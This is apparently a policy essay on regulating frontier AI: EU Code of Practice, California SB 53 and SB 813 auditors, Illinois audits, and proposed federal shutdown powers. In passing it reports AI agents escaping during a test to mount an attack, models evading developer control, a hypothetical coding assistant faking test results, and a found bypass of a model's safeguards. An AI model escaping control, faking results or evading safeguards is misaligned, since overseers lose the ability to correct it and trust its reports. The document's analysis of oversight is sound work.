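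In food safety, companies write some of the detailed rules themselves. Since the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to list the points at which bacteria could enter or multiply, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they stay within the limits. In this way, each plant turns the open duty to produce safe meat into rules such as "cook to 71°C".

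Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited fields where companies differ too much for one prescribed method and where the regulator cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers build and protect their models in different ways and nobody can measure how well a company prevents a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

The evidence that planning duties work is moderately good. In "Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?" (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories in US states that required pollution-prevention planning with factories elsewhere. The factories that had to plan cut their toxic chemical releases by more, and the difference lasted up to six years. Massachusetts law required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out, so some of the benefit probably came from managers noticing waste they could cheaply avoid.

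Planning duties can also produce worthless documents. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, federal regulators had already approved the company's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live in the Gulf, and gave contact details for a scientist who had died years earlier. Other oil companies' plans mentioned walruses too. The regulators had checked that the plans existed without testing whether they would work.

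Food inspectors can get around this problem by having a laboratory test a plant's meat for salmonella, however good the plant's plan looks. No such test exists for the risk that a developer will lose control of its model. The nearest substitutes are tests by outsiders and reports of smaller incidents, so management-based regulation of AI depends heavily on both.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

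Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts, with comments from about a thousand participants, turned these duties into the ten commitments of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

| Duty in Article 55 | What the Code adds | What the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
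| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols | Outside evaluators as well as the provider's own staff, with exceptions | Which tests to run, and what result should cause alarm |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Four risks that every provider must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | How much of each risk is acceptable |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | A first report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Whether a cybersecurity breach is "serious" |
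| Provide adequate cybersecurity | A written goal naming the kinds of attacker the provider intends to keep out | How much protection is enough against each |

The third duty shows a standard becoming a rule. A provider has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A cybersecurity breach does not have to injure anyone to count, so the 5-day deadline could apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which SB 53's categories probably do not cover. As in California, though, the period starts only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

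The second duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, remains more open-textured when the Code turns it into detailed rules. The Code requires the provider to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If the provider concludes that a risk is unacceptable, it must not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

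OpenAI, which signed the Code, publishes tiers of this kind in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model is "High" in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a "novice" trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual assistance" means help beyond what the person could have got from older tools. OpenAI committed not to release such a model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

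Each document is more specific than the one above it. The Act does not require a threshold, the Code does, and OpenAI's framework identifies the ability that matters. But none of them contains a number. If 10% of students in a group working without the model complete a task, and 14% in a group using it do, OpenAI must first decide whether the difference of four percentage points is "meaningful".

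The Code's drafters could set a number of days without expertise in biology, but there is no agreed figure for how much help to a novice is too much. The Code therefore contains rules where they were easy to write and leaves the harder questions to the companies. This still improves on Article 55 alone, because a provider must state before releasing a model what result would have stopped the release. It must also give its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the regulator can question a weak threshold before an accident happens.

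### What a provider gets by signing

Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Signing the Code does not give the provider a safe harbour, because only meeting the harmonised standard would create a formal presumption of compliance.

Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. A provider that does not sign can expect more requests for information. It also has to show that its own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, which makes the Code the benchmark for non-signatories too.

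The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers signed. Companies that did not sign must still obey Article 55 if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

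The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce demands for documents, run its own tests on a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

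As of early December 2026, no fine under these powers and no formal finding against a signatory is publicly known. Four months is a short time, since the Commission must hear a provider's answer to its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The AI Office could also be doing a lot of work out of public view, because it handles frameworks and model reports in confidence. If it has told one provider that the provider's threshold for "meaningful" help is too high, the others may not know, whereas every company can learn from a published court decision.

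### A company's own words as law

In California, SB 53 holds each large frontier developer to a framework it writes itself rather than to a code of practice. In its findings, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature said that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

The statute also lets companies settle some smaller questions. A developer's framework must explain how it decides that a model has been modified enough to need a new transparency report, so the developer sets the test for one of its own duties. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses, the developer must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It can black out passages to protect trade secrets or security if it describes what it removed and why.

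OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good test of this arrangement because its commitments range from simple procedures to broad promises.

| Commitment in the April 2025 version | What the state would have to prove | How easily OpenAI could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| A group of internal advisers reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards | That the review did not happen | Easily, since this is a matter of fact |
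| A model that gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological threat counts as High | That the help was meaningful and OpenAI classified the model wrongly | Only in a glaring case |
| A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | That the safeguards were insufficient | Only after a dispute between experts |
| OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but must say so publicly | That OpenAI relaxed them in silence | Relaxing them is allowed, so only the silence is a breach |

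The state could most easily enforce the commitments about meetings and announcements. The commitments that matter most for safety are standards, and to enforce them the attorney general would need the same expert evidence as in a negligence case.

A dispute of this kind arose in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently over long periods.

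If OpenAI's reply is a good defence, a company benefits from writing its framework unclearly. In contract law, however, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. SB 53 does not specify whether judges should interpret frameworks the same way. Bonta's suit in November did not help answer this question because it concerned a different event.

Mondaq reports that OpenAI has since published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It was published on the day in May 2026 that the Illinois House passed SB 315. A developer with two such documents can put its precise commitments in the voluntary one and its general commitments in the one the state can enforce, and a court would have to know which document is enforceable.

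### Does the law reward vagueness?

Under SB 53, a company that tells the public more about its safety commitments can face a penalty that a vaguer company with identical practices avoids. For example, one company might promise that at least five outside biologists will test every model for 20 days before release, while another promises to "seek external input where appropriate". If both release a model after three biologists have tested it for 12 days, the first has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million, but the second has probably broken nothing.

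Several things limit the advantage of a vague framework. Failing to publish a "compliant" document is a violation too, so California's attorney general could argue that a framework made up of phrases like "where appropriate" does not describe how the developer approaches the ten subjects. A developer that has signed the EU's Code also needs measurable tiers for the AI Office, and may not want to keep a vaguer set for California. Customers and investors may also prefer a company that makes firm promises.

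The company can also rewrite its promise. Under SB 53 it has 30 days from making a material change to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. The first company could have cut its 20 days to 12 just before the release without breaking the law. This flexibility encourages companies to make precise promises by reducing the risk, but it also makes those promises less valuable to the public. The remaining sanction is embarrassment, since the company has to publish its reason, and a competitor's upcoming launch would be an embarrassing one to give.

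SB 53 probably gives companies a mild incentive to write vague frameworks. The incentive is mild partly because the maximum fine is low. If the legislature changed only the maximum fine, raising it to $100 million, lawyers would strike every number from the frameworks. Larger penalties for breaking a framework need to come with minimum requirements for what it contains.

### How much detail to ask for

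Scott Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make in implementing SB 53. They call the reasoning behind the law "trust but verify". Because companies have most of the expertise, the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check the claims. On that reasoning, a framework needs enough detail for an outsider to check it.

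An outsider can't check whether a company has kept the promise "We rigorously assess biological risk." A checkable version would be "If novices using the model complete more than a fifth of a named set of laboratory tasks, we will not release it until an outside team has failed to get past our filters for ten days." An outsider can check the score, the delay and the ten days separately. A fifth may be too high a threshold, but critics can say so before the release.

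More detail can make a public framework worse. A named test goes out of date, and a company that has published it may train its models to do well on it without making them safer. A full description of a filter would help an attacker avoid it. These are reasons for a short public framework with a longer confidential annex, but SB 53 does not require the annex. It allows a company to redact its framework and requires the company to keep the unredacted text for five years, but not to send that text to the state.

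California also has no official who can send back a framework that lacks detail, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general write a template. The New York office that will administer the RAISE Act can write rules, so New York may decide before California does how detailed a framework must be. Any company that uses one document for both states would have to meet New York's requirement.

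### What an auditor can certify

An auditor is an outsider whom a company or the state engages to check the company's claims. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire one every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that this requirement would have started in 2030 and was removed as a concession to opponents. The committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, lists several other Californian bills that proposed AI audits, including bills on chatbots and health care. None that required an audit had become law.

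According to the analysis, the likely explanation is in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. They called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures, certification or penalties for bad work. The groups had their own reasons to oppose audits, but the committee agreed that the lack of a framework for auditors was the main obstacle.

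From 2028, Illinois requires each large frontier developer to have a yearly audit, with the auditor given access to all reasonably necessary materials. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, set out the methods used, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, and the state can ask for the full report.

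Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In finance, those standards cover how to check a company's accounts, such as how to gather evidence and remain independent. Separate accounting principles determine what the accounts should look like. The Illinois Act has no equivalent of those principles for AI, so auditors assess a company against the Act's own open-ended duties and whatever the company wrote in its framework.

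Auditing is straightforward where the framework contains a rule. Suppose a company promises a safety test after every update to a model but skips it for 20 of the 200 updates it makes in a year. An auditor who examines 10 updates at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one failure, and one who examines 30 has a 97% chance.

If a company has promised "appropriate safeguards", an auditor can confirm that the company has a procedure for deciding what is appropriate, that it followed the procedure, and that somebody senior signed the result. To certify that the safeguards were appropriate, the auditor would have to invent a criterion, however many records it examined. Professional rules bar American accountants from giving an opinion unless the criteria are suitable, which includes being objective and reasonably measurable. Without such criteria, they can still carry out an agreed list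 of checks and report what they found.

Other proposals would ask more of the auditor.

| Scheme | Must a developer use it? | What the auditor judges | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Whether the developer substantially complied with the Act | The public sees a summary; the state can ask for the report |
| Discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | Compliance, and whether the developer's framework is adequate | A federal centre, which can refer cases to the attorney general |
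| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Yes, regularly | Whether the evaluator agrees with the developer's own risk report | The public |
| California SB 813 | No | The risks of a system, by methods that the auditor proposes | No requirement to publish results |
| California's proposal of November 2026 | Yes, throughout a model's life | Compliance with the state's standards | The state, without redactions |

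The federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would require licensed auditors to judge whether a framework is adequate and whether the developer adequately mitigates the risks it finds. An auditor would decide roughly what a court decides in a negligence case, but before any harm occurs and with access to the company's staff and records. Two auditors could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same framework, and the summary of the draft in the committee's analysis includes no way to resolve the disagreement.

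Anthropic's proposal avoids this difficulty by asking for a published review instead of a certificate. The evaluator reads the developer's unredacted risk report, examines its most capable models, and states whether it disagrees with the report's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. A review suits an open criterion because an expert can explain a disagreement without a pass mark. It is less useful to an official who needs to know whether a company has broken the law.

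### California's verifiers

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, tries to create a profession of AI auditors (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency can suspend or remove designated organizations that do poor work, misrepresent their methods or have conflicts of interest.

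The state will therefore decide which verifiers are qualified to judge AI systems, and the verifiers will decide how to judge them. The version that the committee analysed in July would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for compliance with state law and "advanced" standards for companies that wanted to show they exceeded it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It also warned that the commission's standards could work like regulations without going through the usual public procedure. The final law has no commission and no standards for models.

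The legislature also removed the reward for using a verifier, which would have mattered when someone injured by a certified model sued the developer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the reward shrank over the bill's successive versions.

- In the first version, certification was an affirmative defence, so the developer could have avoided liability even if it had been careless.
- In the second, certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. This would have changed less than it appears to, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness.
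- In the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The jury hears about it and gives it whatever weight it likes.

The first version would have made the verifiers' methods a safe harbour, in effect letting private bodies define reasonable care. A certificate from the weakest verifier would have been as good a defence as any other. The final version avoids that danger, but it leaves a developer little legal reason to pay for an audit that no law requires. The reasons would be commercial, such as a request from a customer or insurer.

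A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it prohibits auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it, and from auditing when they have an interest that "would reasonably be expected" to impair their independence. The first prohibition is a rule and the second is a standard. If an auditor violates either one, the state can remove them from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

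### Standards set by the state

In an order of September 18, 2026, Newsom asked for ways to strengthen these laws. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one idea in the order was to check companies' frameworks against standards that a verification organization deemed adequate. The report that followed in November instead recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards and that independent bodies verify compliance during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's press release lists this recommendation first.

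According to UA.News, licensed verifiers under the proposal would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, carry out ongoing assessments, and report unredacted findings to the state. California's arrangement would then be much like the EU's, with the state setting the standards instead of the Code's drafters and a private verifier between the state and the company.

The proposal would fix the main weakness of SB 53, because a company could no longer satisfy the law by keeping a weak promise. It would also give auditors a criterion set outside the company. But the state would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question that the drafters of the Code could not answer. If the baseline standard is "adequate protection against biological misuse", the procedure that a verifier writes to test it will determine what companies must do in practice.

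Some of the report's advisers may prefer this. One of the four, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that lawmakers have concentrated on what the rules for AI should be and neglected the institutions that produce rules. She favours "regulatory markets", in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services. If several verifiers tested similar models, the state could compare their methods and see which ones found problems that the others missed, which it could not do with a single government test.

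Competition among verifiers could also weaken testing. If one verifier's procedure takes ten weeks and another's takes two, a company racing to release a model will choose the second, and the first will have to shorten its procedure or lose customers. The state would have to notice that the quicker test was worse and withdraw the verifier's licence. To do that, it would need its own experts, and the scheme exists partly because such experts are scarce.

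### Who pays the auditor

SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. Neither law stops a company from switching to a more lenient verifier or auditor the following year.

Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to a CalMatters story that the Long Beach Post republished. Auditors can depend on the companies for access to models as well as for fees. METR's investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California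 is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model came from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. "Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment there. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

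California's November report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. The Gujarat experiment, which combined random assignment with repeat checks, is a strong argument for assigning them. Random assignment would remove the pressure on auditors to please a customer. Repeat checks, however, work well only for the parts of a framework that contain rules. The Gujarat auditors were measuring emissions against a numerical limit, so a second measurement could expose a false report. If two verifiers disagree about whether safeguards are "adequate", that does not show that the first was dishonest, or even wrong.

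### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies come to control their regulator. Frontier AI law is exposed to it at every stage described here, because the companies employ so many of the people who understand the subject. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained while the EU's Code was being drafted that model providers had closer access to the drafters than other participants did. In California, SB 813 requires the agency to include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups advising on its criteria.

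Open wording leaves a law more exposed to the influence of whoever supplies the detail, since that detail makes up most of the law. Experts also move between policy work, industry and government. According to the author list of *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar had earlier helped to lead the group that wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which SB 53 draws. Another of the paper's writers, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of this shows that anyone's advice was slanted, but the group of people who write, apply and comply with these laws is small.

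Excluding company engineers would probably make the standards worse, because an agency that does not know how developers run their tests may require something useless. SB 813 takes a better approach by seating competitors together, along with AI safety experts. An engineer from one company knows when a safeguard that a rival calls impossible is actually cheap. But competitors also share some interests, and all of them might like a low standard, or an expensive one that a newcomer could not afford.

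Publication is a further protection, but the current arrangements provide it unevenly. Anyone can compare the EU's Code with its earlier drafts to see which commitments became weaker. SB 813 requires the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers and to report the working groups' findings to the legislature, but not to publish the comments it receives. The Chamber of Commerce's complaint about procedure, which it made to protect its members, applies here too. If the agency had to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them, the public could see who had asked for each change.

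## Powers to stop a model: numbers combined with judgement

An auditor can report that a model could cause a disaster, but someone else has to decide whether to stop the model. On October 16, 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill that covers this decision. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the government could block a model's release or use under the bill only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

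Like the same figures in SB 53, the two figures set how bad the harm must be but not how likely, so the test is less of a bright-line rule than it looks.

### Two officials and one danger

Suppose two officials at the Commerce Department examine a model that might help criminals wreck equipment at power stations. They agree that the attack would do $2 billion of damage, which meets the $1 billion test, but one puts the chance of it at 2% and the other at 30%. They can still disagree about whether the law lets them act, because the first may think a 2% chance is too remote to count as imminent.

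If suspending the model would cost its developer and customers $450 million, the officials would also disagree about whether to suspend it. The first expects the attack to cost $40 million on average (2% of $2 billion) and would let the model keep running. The second expects the attack to cost $600 million on average and would suspend the model.

The two officials may disagree less than they think. A 2% chance each month is about a 22% chance over a year, so if the first official was thinking of the next month and the second of the next year, their estimates are close. A drafter who wanted to set a probability would therefore have to set a period too, as in "a 10% chance within 12 months". The officials would still argue, because nobody could measure that chance, but they would be estimating the same thing.

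Applying the $1 billion threshold also requires judgement. Engineers can count the operations in a training run, but the damage from an attack that has not happened can only be forecast. An honest forecast might range from $300 million to $4 billion, and the official would then have to judge how much of that range must exceed $1 billion for the threshold to be met.

The line can also exclude the greater danger. A model with a 90% chance of enabling $900 million of damage has an expected damage of $810 million, about twenty times that of a model with a 2% chance of enabling $2 billion, but only the second model meets the test for size.

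### What "imminent" adds

Anthropic's draft competes with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, after revising their June discussion draft. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, so the definition requires the risk to be present but does not require the harm to be near.

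The difference matters if a model gives a terrorist group a workable plan today for an attack next year, because the risk is present but the deaths would come later. The government would rely on the definition. The developer would argue that "imminent" must mean something more, since every foreseeable and material risk is "present" in this sense.

Other federal statutes are more exact. The hazardous materials transportation law defines an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of serious harm before officials could finish a formal proceeding to reduce the risk. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington similarly held that serious harm from a pesticide could be imminent if it was likely within the year or two that the ordinary process for withdrawing the pesticide would take. That court's decisions bind the Washington judges who would hear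 cases under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act. But frontier AI law has no ordinary process for withdrawing a model, so a judge would have no obvious period to use when deciding whether harm is imminent.

### The same figures with different jobs

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to determine which dangers a company must write about in its framework and report to the state. A company that misjudges whether a 2% risk is "material" may leave a few paragraphs out of its framework. When the same thresholds determine whether the government may stop a model, a misjudgement can shut down a product that millions of people use, or leave a dangerous one running.

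| Text | Size of harm | How likely or how soon | Source of the harm | What the finding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Duties to plan and report |
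| FRONTIER Act | Same figures | "Foreseeable and material", and "present or impending" | Much the same, plus help with cyber weapons | The Commerce Secretary may stop the model |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Same figures | Foreseeable and imminent | Biological weapon, cyberattack or evading control | A judge may stop the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; no minimum for loss of control | Must already have happened | Conduct the developer or operator did not intend | The Homeland Security Secretary may order a shutdown |

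The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* calls the draft's test similar to SB 53's, but the draft's reported list of sources of risk is shorter. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and thefts and killings by a model acting alone, unless those acts also involve a cyberattack or an escape from control.

Two laws can set the same dollar threshold but count different losses. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to or loss of property and excludes falls in share value, so it might not count sales that businesses lose in a cyberattack. The AI Kill Switch Act counts "economic damages", which should include lost sales. The FRONTIER Act also requires a single incident, so ten separate attacks costing $200 million each would not meet the threshold unless the government could show that they were one campaign.

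The figures in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are closer to a true bright line, because investigators can count deaths that have occurred and eventually add up the losses. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, citing the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Homeland Security can act only after a "covered incident" has occurred, so its decision doesn't depend on forecasts, but it also can't use the power to prevent the incident.

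The bill also has other triggers, joined by "or", that require no harm, so the Secretary can act before anyone dies. One is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a coding assistant that fakes its test results. The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, so a full shutdown over faked results would probably fail, but proportionality is also a matter of judgement. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped, so the company could argue that the exclusion covers the attack that prompted the bill.

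### Who decides, on what proof and how quickly

Since none of these texts fixes the probability of future harm, the outcome depends on whose estimate counts.

Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask the US District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend a model, so a federal judge's estimate of the risk would count. The government could not block a model without a judge's approval, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, and it can last about 14 days. But a party seeking a longer preliminary injunction normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely,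 not merely possible. If the draft keeps that test, the official who estimates 2% would almost certainly lose, and the one who estimates 30% might lose too.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and can skip advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending contractors and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, a standard well below "more likely than not".

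The Secretary has 30 days to answer, so a developer that uses all its 10 days might not hear until day 40. The provisional order lapses by day 45, which leaves the Secretary at most five days to issue a final order. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding. No court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. After that, the judge decides only whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. If the Secretary gave good reasons for an estimate of 30%, the judge would uphold the order even if the developer's experts said 2% and the judge privately agreed with them.

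The bright-line rules in the FRONTIER Act are its time limits. The date an order lapses is clear, and a Secretary who cannot make the case within 45 days cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These limits restrain the Secretary without defining how dangerous a model must be to justify an order.

The bill's other number, a threshold of 10^26 training operations, is less useful. The emergency power applies only to models above it, so the power could not be used on the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic says fell below it. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though it directs them to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

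The AI Kill Switch Act gives the developer less protection after an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can then challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act sets the figure at $10 million a day but also allows up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

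California's proposal is the least detailed. The November 2026 report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio says the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Wiblin says the danger must be imminent and the company must not already be acting. The second condition would require judgement, because someone would have to decide whether a company that had noticed an escape but was still running the model two hours later was "acting". The published summaries don't specify a level of proof or which official would sign the order. Because the order would take effect immediately, a court could review it only afterwards.

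| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A state official |
| Proof | Commerce must persuade the judge | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing; a written finding for a final order | A determination that an incident has occurred | Not yet specified |
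| When it takes effect | When the judge orders it | When the developer receives it | Not specified, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend it | At once |
| Court review | Before the order | After a final order, which may take 45 days | On petition within 60 days | Afterwards |
| Status in early December 2026 | Unpublished draft | Introduced; in committee | Introduced | Recommendation to the legislature |

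LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It and the AI Kill Switch Act will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Punchbowl's unnamed sources, as relayed by Newsquawk, said that disagreements with Anthropic, including one over Commerce's power to seek injunctions, held up a bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar.

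California could move first. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". If the legislature passed such a bill in a special session, it would need only a simple majority, and the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. The FRONTIER Act would not clearly stop it, because the Act would override new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but shutdown orders are not on that list. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts as targets. California might therefore keep the power to stop a model but lose the reports it would use to decide when to do so.

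### The June 2026 suspension

The federal government has already stopped a model without any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off all its customers to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were American. ModernAction's *Export Controls Imposed on Anthropic Following Urgent Demand*, a summary of press coverage, says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

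The government used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may buy or learn and were not designed for deciding whether a model is safe enough to stay online. The controls set no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses and do not require a finding that harm is imminent. The statute behind them exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

Amazon seems to have set off the order by telling the government that its researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards, according to an excerpt posted by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to limit its hacking abilities, and Anthropic had released it to the public only the week before. Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's finding was, and its engineers met officials that week. Four House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what risk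 his department had seen. Two of them, Lieu and Obernolte, introduced the two House bills about six weeks later.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The speed of the order is the best argument for a general power. If Amazon had found a real flaw in the safeguards of a model that could attack power grids, 90 minutes would have been better than a week in court. The speed also makes the decision hard to assess, since the public still does not know how likely or how large Commerce thought the harm was. Its officials may have had good evidence that they could not publish.

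Each of the proposed laws would have handled the episode differently. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the possible bypass created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it seems Homeland Security could not have acted, because finding a weakness in a safeguard is not a covered incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have issued a provisional order the same day. The suspension lasted 19 days, within the 45-day limit, so it could have begun and ended without a judge looking at its merits. Anthropic would have received the government's reasons and a chance to fix the problem, and Congress would have had a copy of the order within three days instead of having to write and ask.

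The FRONTIER Act might not have applied. It makes its own procedure the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could argue that foreign access to sensitive technology is a different ground and keep using export controls. Anthropic's draft appears to close more of this gap. It reportedly bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model, whatever their reason, but the exact wording is not public.

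### Arguments over discretion and fixed conditions

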